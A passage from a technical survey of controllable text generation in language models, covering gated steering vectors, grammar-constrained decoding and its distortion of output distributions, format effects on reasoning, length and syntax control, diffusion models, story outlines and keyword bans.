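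The fixed-strength vector nearly matched the prompt for German but scored far lower for Arabic. The Arabic average combines model scores ranging from 17.2 for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.2 for Aya Expanse. The vector's lead in English comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 20.0 when the prompt asked for English and 99.7 with the vector.

A fixed strength applies the same push to every token, whether or not the text already has the attribute. The gated method replaces the constant with a strength that depends on the current activation:

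α = w · h + b

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and each layer has its own gate. The steering vector itself stays the same. Each gate learns from just 60 examples of the wanted output. Left alone, training can shrink the gates until they do almost nothing, so it also includes a penalty for straying from the best fixed strength.

The gates learn to steer strongly at some layers and tokens and barely at others. This raised the Arabic score from 64.1 to 86.1 and closed most of the gap to prompting across the nine languages. It also harmed the models' general knowledge less than a fixed strength did. On standard tests with two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with a fixed strength and 68.1% with gates.

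The gated vector's clear failure was informality, where it scored 15.4, well below both alternatives. The models probably write fairly formally by default, which would make the high formality scores easy to achieve and informality the harder test.

### When to use a vector

An instruction is the better first choice for a style that is easy to name. It needs no examples, works on models available only through a company's interface, and got the best results in AxBench and for most languages in the 2026 study. A vector requires access to the model's activations, and users must calculate it and search for the right strength again for every model. That makes it impractical for a phrase a user has just thought of, which is why Zhang, Liu and colleagues adjusted output probabilities instead. Vectors lower accuracy on knowledge tests, which is another reason to avoid them when the facts matter more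 than the tone.

A vector makes more sense when a developer runs an open model, needs the same attribute in thousands of replies and has time to calibrate it. It can work when the model doesn't follow the instruction, as happened when Llama 3.1 8B was tested with English. It may also suit a style that is easier to illustrate than to describe, such as one author's manner, because it needs only contrasting examples. Since a vector acts on every token, it might prevent the drift that Jin and colleagues saw when they prompted a model to keep its Japanese simple, but neither AxBench nor the 2026 study tested long conversations.

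The main appeal of a steering vector is often its adjustable strength, but there is little evidence that adjusting it gives precise control over degree. AxBench and the 2026 study both give higher scores to replies that show more of the attribute, so their results don't show whether a vector can make a text moderately formal. A developer who needs a particular level of an attribute should first measure the output at several strengths.

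## Format and grammar: restricting the allowed tokens

Unlike formality, JSON validity is all-or-nothing. A program will reject a file for one missing bracket, so a method that gets the format right 95% of the time leaves the developer to catch the other 5%. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break the format. This guarantees only the form of the output, and enforcing it can change what the model writes.

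### Masking one token at a time

Suppose a program needs restaurant ratings in the form {"rating": 4}, with a whole number from 1 to 5. Software first converts the schema, a description of the permitted fields and values, into a finite automaton, which records how far through the format the text has got. Generation then repeats four steps:

1. Find the tokens that the automaton allows in its current state.
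2. Set the probability of every other token to zero (this is the "mask").
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, α, so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw a token and move the automaton to its next state.

After the colon, the automaton allows only the digits 1 to 5. For example, the base model might give "4" a probability of 0.3, "5" 0.1, "four" 0.4 and "excellent" 0.2. The mask removes the two words, which leaves a total probability of α = 0.4. Dividing by α gives "4" a probability of 0.75 and "5" 0.25. After the digit, the automaton allows only the closing bracket.

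A finite automaton is enough for a record with a fixed layout. JSON allows lists nested to any depth, and matching their brackets takes a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. The automaton puts each opening bracket on the stack and removes it at the matching close, and the text can end only when the stack is empty. Programming languages also need a pushdown automaton because their syntax follows a context-free grammar, a set of rules that build larger pieces from smaller ones. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which takes the unfinished text and the grammar and returns the allowed next tokens.

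### When tokens and grammar symbols don't line up

The smallest units of a grammar, such as a number, a keyword or a bracket, are called terminals. A model's tokens need not start and end where terminals do, so engines check text in two stages. A lexer groups characters into terminals, and a parser checks the order of the terminals.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for bit operations. The model is writing "(bvand s t)" and has so far produced the tokens "(", "b" and "v". The parser moves only when a terminal is complete, so it's still at the opening bracket. But the lexer has already narrowed the options to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor", so the next token can only begin with "a", "l" or "o".

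A token can also cover more than one terminal. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives an example from video game code, where the single token "({" spans two segments that the parser handles separately. Forcing the model to stop after "(" would make it write the two characters as separate tokens, which may be an unusual sequence for it. The paper instead uses token healing, which removes the token, keeps the part that fits, and requires the next token to begin with that part, so the model can choose "({" again.

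### Keeping the mask fast

The simplest way to build a mask is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000, so this can take longer than running a small model. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three common shortcuts. If the grammar rejects a token, it also rejects every longer token that starts with the same characters. Tokens that produce the same terminals can share one check. For each parser state, the engine can work out in advance which tokens are always or never allowed.

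That leaves tokens such as "]}", whose validity depends on brackets deeper in the stack. Li, Dong and colleagues compute in advance which stacks would accept each token, then combine the results into one classifier that gives the whole mask after reading the stack once. They computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines did for programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON. Preparing a complex grammar can take a long time, but the results are reusable. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, had already made preparation about 18 times faster than existing approaches.

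A constraint can save time overall. Where the format permits only one continuation, as with a field name, the program can insert it instead of having the model generate it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 6.4 milliseconds per token on function-call schemas with the Guidance engine, compared with 15.4 without a constraint.

### How far the guarantee extends

An engine can enforce only the features of the schema language that it implements. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six engines on most of them. The table gives the share of schemas for which each engine produced a valid record. Medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and hard ones 100 to 500. (Google's engine, the sixth, supported almost none of the medium or hard ones.)

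| Engine | Function calls | Medium | Hard | Hard, counting only schemas the engine accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 38% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of the hard schemas but handled all those it accepted. Outlines lost many points because of a 40-second time limit. The comparison isn't quite even, because the open engines ran with a 1-billion-parameter Llama and OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model.

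Geng and colleagues also distinguish over-constrained engines, which block valid records, from under-constrained ones, which let invalid records through. On an official test suite with 45 categories of features, XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only three categories but let invalid records through in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and let invalid records through in one. Failing to compile is safer because the developer finds out. Engines have probably improved since January 2025, but masking cannot prevent a record from being cut off if it reaches the length limit before its closing bracket.

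### Valid texts in the wrong proportions

Even with a perfect mask, sampling draws from the wrong distribution. Suppose a calendar program needs the start time of a 5 p.m. meeting on the 24-hour clock, written as hours, a colon and minutes. The base model starts with "5" 90% of the time and "17" 10% of the time. After "5" it nearly always continues with "p.m.", so a valid ending follows only 1% of the time, compared with 90% after "17".

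Conditioning on a valid format weights each opening by the chance that the model will complete it in that format. That gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "5" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "17", so "5" should have about 9% of the total. Masking leaves "5" at 90%, because "5:00" and "17:00" are both valid times. The mask then blocks "p.m." and forces a colon, so the meeting is entered in the calendar at 5 a.m. instead of 5 p.m.

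In terms of Bayes' rule, masking uses a crude attribute model that scores any prefix 1 if it has at least one valid ending, however unlikely. The correct score is the probability that the base model will finish the text validly. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this probability expected future grammaticality. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. With masking, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because every output that began with 0 had to become 00000.

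Speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a faster model proposes tokens and the main model checks them, doesn't remove the distortion. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that speculative decoding with masks still samples from the masked distribution, not the exact one.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how far each masked step moves the output distribution from the base model's. If the base model gives the allowed tokens a total probability of α, masking the rest adds −log α to the KL divergence from the base model. In the calendar example, the opening adds nothing, while forcing a colon adds 4.6 after "5" and 0.1 after "17". The total KL divergence, averaged over masked outputs, is 4.16, compared with 2.31 for exact conditioning.

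Masking favours texts whose α values have a small product, because the masked probability of a finished text is its base probability divided by that product. Masking therefore makes "5:00" 100 times as likely as under the base model, but "17:00" only 1.1 times as likely.

A large negative log probability for the allowed tokens doesn't always mean distortion. If every valid record must begin with a curly bracket that the base model gives a probability of 0.001, the negative log probability at that step is 6.9, but forcing the bracket multiplies the probability of every valid record by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. The forced bracket may still do harm by putting the model in an unfamiliar context. Exact conditioning wouldn't prevent this, because its texts must begin with the same bracket.

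### Three kinds of correction

Park and colleagues' method learns from its own samples. The first draw uses ordinary masking, which in the calendar example will probably give "5:00". The program then records that the base model gave forbidden tokens 99% of the probability after "5", and lowers the score of "5" from 1 to 0.01. On the next draw, "5" has a chance of about 8%. Once the program has also drawn "17:00" and lowered its score to 0.9, the chance of "5" settles at the correct 9%.

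The method provably converges to the exact distribution, but real grammars have far more than two branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B. On one string-editing problem, the method produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12. On another, the method produced 69 and masking produced 363. The method gave correct answers 38% more often than masking on the bit-vector problems and 73% less often on string problems that both methods could solve. Exact sampling only restores the base model's probabilities, so it helps when the base model tends to be right. Masking's bias will sometimes favour the right answer by chance.

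This method is also slow. When Özgü and colleagues ran it, it took 16.6 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking, and about 84 minutes for a single sample with a full grammar for SQL, the database query language. Their alternative does the learning once per grammar. They draw 1,000 unconstrained texts, note which ones are valid, and train a small classifier to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. This is essentially FUDGE with a grammar in place of a topic. Across 14 bit-vector grammars, the average divergence from the exact distribution fell from 0.16 with masking to 0.04, at about the same speed as masking. Results on four SQL queries were mixed, and masking did best on the only query that joined tables. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead backtracks during generation, depending on how much probability the mask has removed.

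*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed steering language models with sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects the proportions by writing several texts in parallel. Suppose nine copies of the calendar entry begin with "5" and one with "17". At the next step, the program multiplies each copy's weight by α, which is 0.01 for the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine copies now have a combined weight of 0.09, against 0.9 for the tenth, so "5" has its correct share of 9%. The program then redraws ten copies in proportion to their weights, which mostly replaces "5" with "17", and continues writing.

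The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) check whether a database column belongs to the table in the query, or run a simulation to see whether a stated goal matches a plan. They tested each part separately with ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy for the first two tasks and drug-likeness for molecules.

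| Method | Planning goals | SQL queries | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.559 | 0.189 |
| Masking with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.228 |
| Corrected weights, slow checks and redrawing | 0.419 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

Correcting the weights alone improved results modestly on two tasks and not at all on planning goals. Most of the improvement on planning goals and molecules came with the slow checks, which add information that the grammar lacks. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort code-like tasks less than ordinary prose.

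Reddy and colleagues change the context instead. The model first writes a free draft, then produces the structured answer under a mask with the draft in its prompt. After a draft that ends with the answer, the required brackets and field names are much more probable, so α is higher and each masked step changes the model's distribution less. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. Masking alone gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while drafting first gave the correct answer, 14.

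Across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems, drafting raised the average share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama improved from 15.2% to 39.0% on school maths problems. These gains may not come from a higher α alone, because the draft also gives the model space to work out the answer, whereas the schema in the equation example has only one field, for the final answer.

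### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks but raise it on classification, where a format narrows the possible answers. Models that answered freely and then converted their answers to the format did about as well as with no format. *Say What You Mean*, Kurt's rebuttal for a company that makes structured-generation software, blamed the drop in accuracy on poor prompts and schemas.

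Geng and colleagues repeated three of the disputed tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a schema that put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field. Every engine matched or beat unconstrained generation. Guidance did best, raising accuracy on school maths problems from 80.1% to 83.8%. The Guidance project publishes the benchmark, but the other engines didn't reduce accuracy either.

Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking, and they differ on which does more harm. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Grammar-aligned decoding can correct only the smaller of these losses. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant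 effect, 36 already showed it before any masking. Reddy and colleagues found that masking did more harm on competition maths. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by another 9 to 28.

Different models may explain part of the gap, but how much room the schema leaves for reasoning probably matters more. A mask that allows only a final answer stops the model from writing out its steps, while a request for the same format in the prompt doesn't. The effect can be large. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of hard maths problems when it could reason freely and 51% in a mode that required valid JSON but no particular fields. When the interface forced it to submit its answer as a function call, it wrote almost no reasoning and solved 10%.

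Fan also found large losses on the same hard problems without any mask, when the prompt asked for a detailed JSON record of each solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected (89.3% without JSON, 88.7% with it), but the smaller Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Asking for the same details in prose lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains a small part of the loss. Much of the rest came from answers that hit the token limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points, and its loss remained with four times the token limit.

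However, when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without masking, they saw no loss for Haiku 4.5 and little or none for two other recent closed models. Haiku's large loss in Fan's tests appeared only on the hardest level of a set of competition problems. On four other benchmarks of maths, logic and knowledge, JSON changed its score by at most three points. Fan's schema was also long, so both results could be right. Fan argues that a format does harm when a model is already near its limit, and that this applies to the strongest models too. As evidence, Fan reports that Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, but this is a difference of seven problems out of 133, which is suggestive at best. Fan also cites a causal analysis in which Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

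Researchers disagree much less about the remedy, which is to let the model reason before constraining its format. Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss in Fan's test when it reasoned first and formatted afterwards, and Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss in open models with a second pass or with hidden reasoning before the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in one pass, with a mask that switches on only when the model writes a trigger token. A developer who must keep everything in one record can at least put the reasoning field before the answer, because reasoning written afterwards can't improve it.

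### Valid form, wrong content

A context-free grammar can require an assignment to have a variable on the left, but it can't check that the program has declared the variable. Li, Rahili and Zhao's parser tracks variables and their types as the model generates code, and rebuilds the local grammar to allow only declared variables of a suitable type. For a simplified version of Lua, every program generated this way is free of such errors. Someone must still be able to write a rule for each check.

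*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt, to measure which errors remain once the output has the right format. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model. With either Outlines or XGrammar constraining the output, all of them did.

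Content accuracy also improved, but not always to 100%. With XGrammar, it rose from 77.1% to 98.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 87.1% to 94.3% for Qwen3 0.6B. There were only 14 tasks, so a single failure can change these figures by up to seven points. The constraint fixed all type errors. Two models had written a price as the text "4.98" or "$4.98" where the schema required a number, and they wrote the correct number once the mask ruled out quotation marks.

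Constraints did not help Qwen3 0.6B on a task that required a web search followed by an email. The model called only the search function, with or without a mask, and the schema allowed this because it required at least one call. A stricter schema could have required two, but that would not have ensured a useful email. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and included every required field, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

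## Length, syntax and order of events

A mask works well for JSON because the format's syntax rules determine which tokens can come next at each step. But almost any word could come next in a 300-word summary, a sentence with a given grammatical pattern or a story with a planned plot, and the difficulty is in making the whole text meet the requirement.

### Why models miss a target length

A program can force a text to be exactly 100 words long by blocking the end-of-text marker until word 100 and then allowing only that marker. However, the text may stop in the middle of a sentence. To finish properly, a model has to track how many words remain and start bringing the text to a close in time.

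A model that kept no count of its sentences could only stop with some fixed probability at the end of each one. If that probability were 10%, its texts would average ten sentences with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so answers of one sentence and of thirty would both occur regularly. Real models do better, but not reliably. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, point out that a transformer's attention mechanism has no built-in counter. They asked 11 models how many "tokens" a short sentence contained. Accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and averaged below 20% for ten. The word "tokens" may exaggerate the weakness, since the correct answer was the number of words (or Chinese characters), and the models divide text differently.

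Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, looked for a link between how well models estimate the length of their output and how well they control it. They collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports from three small models, with targets of 100 to 400 tokens, then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. Longer summaries had larger estimation errors and missed their targets by more. Part of this is arithmetic, because an error of 10% is 10 tokens in a 100-token summary and 40 in a 400-token one. The comparison between words and tokens is more persuasive, because Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating words and, with a plain prompt, missed its targets by an average of 33 words but 109 tokens.

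### Supplying the count

If models miss the requested length because they lose count, a visible count should reduce the errors. Xie and Lee's prompt makes the model write a falling number before every word, as in "3 Dogs 2 bark 1 loudly 0", and a program deletes the numbers afterwards. To keep count, the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote. On requests for passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any subject, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time with this prompt and 1.9% with a plain one.

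The countdown worked less well when the model also had to answer a question. On 175 varied tasks with set lengths, it raised GPT-4.1's exact matches from 9.7% to 74.9%, according to the results table (the figure in the abstract is above 95%). A judge model's quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10. When the model wrote a free draft first and then a countdown version in the same reply, 66.9% of results matched exactly and the quality score rose to 5.33. Asking repeatedly, with earlier attempts left in the conversation, gave 67.4% exact matches and a quality score of 5.78, but took about eight rounds per question.

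Counting aloud at least doubles the output, because a 1,000-word text also needs 1,000 markers. A draft adds more. Failed countdowns can also produce large errors. Qwen3-8B's exact matches on the same tasks rose from 2.3% to 40.6%, but its average error rose from 23 words to 464. The reasoning model o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. It already reached 46.9% exact matches with a plain prompt, so countdowns may matter less for newer models that can count before they answer.

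In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) had models number each word of a draft and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. A second version of the prompt asked for an outline and a draft before the count. They tested six models on summaries of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, at eight lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. For four of the models, one of the two numbering prompts came closer to the target length than either plain prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation fell from 14.1% to 8.8% of the target, while Llama 3.1 70B did best with a plain prompt, at 2.7%. A judge model rated the numbered summaries more relevant (0.87 against 0.71 out of 1) and about equally correct.

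On stories, plain prompts did better than the planning prompt for five of the six models. The planning prompt for stories asked for an outline but left out the word-by-word numbering, so this result is better evidence about planning than about counting. For another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, Akinfaderin and colleagues report only 2% more tokens but 57% more time. The token figure is misleading because most of the roughly 8,000 tokens per request must be the letter itself, since the target lengths average only 1,109 words.

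Xiao and colleagues do the counting outside the model. At the end of each sentence, a program pauses generation, inserts the number of tokens, words or sentences used so far, and lets the model continue. On the government reports, this cut Qwen3-8B's average error from 61 words to 21, and quality, again scored by a judge model, barely changed (4.95 to 4.93). Open-ended questions were harder for the same model.

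| Method | Average error in tokens | Within ten tokens of target | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 59.8 | 9% | 7.83 |
| Prompt with a sample answer | 30.6 | 20% | 7.80 |
| Feedback | 61.0 | 37% | 6.78 |
| Feedback with a sample answer | 10.3 | 69% | 7.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.7 | 31% | 8.14 |
| Fine-tuning with feedback | 16.4 | 48% | 8.01 |

Feedback alone quadrupled the share of answers close to the target but left the average error unchanged, so some answers must have missed by a lot. Adding one sample answer that showed the model how to use the running total fixed both these large misses and the loss of quality. Tracking is therefore a large part of the problem, but the model also has to know how to use the count. The method used about a fifth as many tokens as Markergen, an earlier system that can insert counts in the middle of sentences. The method's main practical drawback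 is that its pauses interrupt batching, in which a server generates many replies at once.

Models can also stop far too soon when the target is very long. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each model five times for a story of 100 sections. GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections and 959 words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2 sections and 176 words, both under 5% of the target length. Claude's length hardly varied between runs, so a consistent length doesn't prove control. The paper's remedy is to suppress, during generation, tokens linked to known failures. This raised a base model's average length by 148% and cut the variation in length by 69%.

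These are old models, and some later ones can write at length. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while GPT-4o averaged 1,241.

### Sentences with a given shape

Syntactic control fixes the grammatical structure of a sentence but not its words. The simpler constraint is a part-of-speech pattern, such as pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, which "I ate an apple" satisfies. A parse tree also specifies how the words group into phrases.

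A grammar can define the legal programs in a programming language, but English is too ambiguous for the same approach. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two possible parse trees, depending on who has the telescope. A statistical parser therefore has to estimate how likely a sentence is to have the requested tree.

In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write sentences that fit a given syntax tree. For a tree that fits "There is always a chance", GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective. Its sentences had the right number of words only 42% of the time, so the length problem appears even in a single sentence. The overlap between its trees and the requested ones had an F1 score of 47 out of 100, or 53 with five examples in the prompt. Even when the prompt included a sentence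 with the right tree, which GPT-4 could have copied, the score was only 70.

The much weaker GPT-2 Large did better with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several versions in parallel and copies the promising ones. A parser that reads from left to right scores each unfinished sentence against the tree. With 20 versions, this raised the F1 score from 12 to 28. Copying can't help much if none of the versions contains a suitable next word. When the method also favoured words that suit the required part of speech at each position, the score rose to about 93 with only six versions.

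The text became more repetitive because the part-of-speech model narrowed the vocabulary. The method also stops once it has generated as many words as the tree contains, even if the sentence is incomplete.

### Refining the whole text at once

A left-to-right model can't go back and remove an extra adjective. A diffusion language model starts with pure noise, or with every word hidden, and refines the whole text over many steps. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the version with hidden words, called masked diffusion. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) presents the classic example of syntax control, a system that starts from noise.

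Diffusion-LM represents each word as a list of numbers. During training, a program adds random noise to these numbers in stages, and a network learns to reverse the process. To write a restaurant description, the program fills 64 positions with random numbers, removes the noise over 200 steps, then rounds each position to a word.

Control takes place between the steps. If xₜ is the text with t steps of noise left and c is the target, such as a parse tree, the program adjusts the less noisy version xₜ₋₁ to increase

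λ · log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) + log p(c | xₜ₋₁)

In Diffusion-LM's objective, λ weights the term that keeps the text plausible against the attribute model's score, so a larger λ means weaker control. Diffusion-LM makes three gradient updates at each denoising step. PPLM also follows a classifier's gradient, but it must fix each token before generating the next. Diffusion-LM's classifier evaluates every position from the start, while all of them can still change.

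Li, Thickstun and colleagues compared Diffusion-LM with FUDGE and with versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned separately for each kind of control. Scores are out of 100.

| Target | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech pattern | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Parse tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| A given type of phrase at a given position | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Length, within two of the target | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

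FUDGE did badly on syntax trees because, after one wrong word, its classifier gives every continuation a low score and so offers little guidance. Fine-tuned GPT-2 had trouble recovering from mistakes. In one sample, it wrote a pub's name one word too short, and many of the later phrases were out of place. In another sample, Diffusion-LM wrote a phrase one word too long but dropped a conjunction to make room, so the later phrases still matched.

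Diffusion-LM was a small model (80 million parameters), and this test used only restaurant descriptions. Diffusion-LM took seven times as long as an ordinary model to generate text and was worse at predicting it. Xefteri and colleagues also show that a left-to-right model can follow a parse tree if it has enough guidance about what comes next. The two sets of scores come from different sentences, so they don't show which approach is better.

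*Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model that fills in the most meaningful words early and uses them to guide the rest. This takes extra computation. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) shows how to make a model that generates text from noise follow patterns such as JSON, without training a classifier for each pattern. The usual method of masking invalid tokens doesn't work there because the model has no finished prefix to check them against.

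### Outlines and plots

The order of events is a structural attribute on a larger scale. The usual method is to put a plan in the prompt and write the text one part at a time, so each request covers only the next event. In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) traces this approach from neural story generators of 2018 and 2019 to later systems such as DOC, which writes from a detailed outline.

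A plan can specify suspense as well as events. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) divides a story into seven short beats and gives the model a target level of suspense for each. Each target is how suspenseful the whole story should be by the end of that beat, so the model has to take the earlier beats into account.

Plans can also cause problems. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) warns that a logical mistake in an early step often spreads to everything that follows, and that a rigid outline makes later revision difficult. If a character dies in chapter two of the plan but has to testify in chapter nine, following the plan produces a contradiction.

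Li, Guo and colleagues count such contradictions in long stories. Of their 2,000 prompts, 422 supply a fairly complete plot outline to expand, and 751 give only a minimal setup. A judge model, o4-mini, extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

For most models, stories from a minimal setup had more contradictions per 10,000 words than stories from an outline. Outlines may well help, but the two groups of prompts came from different source stories, which could explain part of the gap. Systems built around planning had no clear advantage. SuperWriter averaged 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words and DOME 1.03, while without such a system GPT-5 averaged 0.11 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52. The four ranked in the same order on timeline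 and plot errors alone. A fairer test would run the same model with and without a planning stage. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a story follows its plan, and a story could reverse the events in its outline without contradicting itself.

Song compared seven ways of organising long-form writing on single chapters, several chapters and whole books. Four of the seven use outlines. No method did best at every scale, and the methods with the best outlines didn't always produce the best texts. The evidence is limited because the same model wrote and judged the material, and only a handful of cases included finished texts. The systems also extracted their outlines from existing texts instead of inventing them.

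*TaleFrame* (2025), an interactive story generator, takes characters, relationships, events and an outline as separate inputs. Removing the outline significantly changed only one of seven quality measures, readability (p = 0.012). With seven independent measures, there is about an 8% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck. Removing the characters or their relationships affected quality more. These scores, too, measure the quality of the story rather than whether its events are in the right order.

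## Keywords: requiring and forbidding words

A keyword is easier to check than a parse tree or a plot, because a program only has to search for it. Forbidding a word and requiring one are very different tasks, though. A program can enforce a ban at each step by masking tokens, as it does for JSON. A required word can still appear later in the text, so until the last few tokens, almost any next word leaves room for it.

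Models also follow bans more reliably than requirements when a prompt contains both. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested 39 model configurations on 58 newspaper puzzles in which the solver makes as many words as possible from seven letters, one of them compulsory. No configuration used a letter outside the set in its final answers, but even the best found only 68% of the accepted words. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, since a model can avoid forbidden letters by writing fewer words.

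### One word, many tokens

To block "Paris", a program has to list the ways a model can write it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, counts a word's original, lower-case, capitalized and all-capitals forms, each with and without a leading space, because these can all be different tokens. The program also has to check what follows "Paris", because "Parisian" is a different word.

Many words take more than one token. GPT-2 splits "snowing" into two, and blocking the first would also block other words that begin with it. The program can instead allow the first token and block the second when it comes right after, but by then the model has started a word that it has to finish some other way.

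Forbidding a word's inflections as well means blocking more tokens. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using a list of related words or anything from the same root. One of their methods worked out the stems of the forbidden words in advance and masked every token that overlapped with the beginning of a stem. This could also block unrelated words. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", so the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" (width). Across all 194 cards, it blocked an average of 469 of about 262,000 tokens.

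Their second method lets the model write freely and checks each word once it is complete. If the word matches a forbidden stem, the program goes back to the start of the word, blocks its first token and continues from there. This leaves "per" and "la" available, but the model has to rewrite some of the text.

Both methods left the target word available because it wasn't on the list of forbidden words, although a Taboo player can't say it either. Without its reasoning mode, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of descriptions under either method, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed the forbidden words and no mask was in place. Synonyms also remain available, so a shop that bans "cheap" from its adverts may get "bargain-basement" instead.

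### Asking a model not to use a word

Where a mask isn't available, the user has to put the ban in the prompt. This often works. Gemma 3 4B followed the Taboo rules on 34.0% of cards when it wasn't given the forbidden words, 91.2% when the prompt listed them and 98.5% with the stem mask.

How well it works depends on how much the model wants to say the word. Rana collected 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and told Qwen2.5-7B to answer in one word without using that answer. If P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban, the fitted chance of a violation is

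1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

which rises from about 5% for a word the model would never have used to 45% for one it was certain to use. Naming the word can even backfire. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to break the ban, and in 13% of the cases where it obeyed. This is a harsh test, because the forbidden word was usually the only good answer. In a longer reply, a model has room to rephrase.

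### Two keywords, four states

The older methods for requiring words build on beam search, which at each step extends the unfinished texts by one word and keeps the b most probable results. Unmodified beam search tends to drop texts that contain an unlikely required word.

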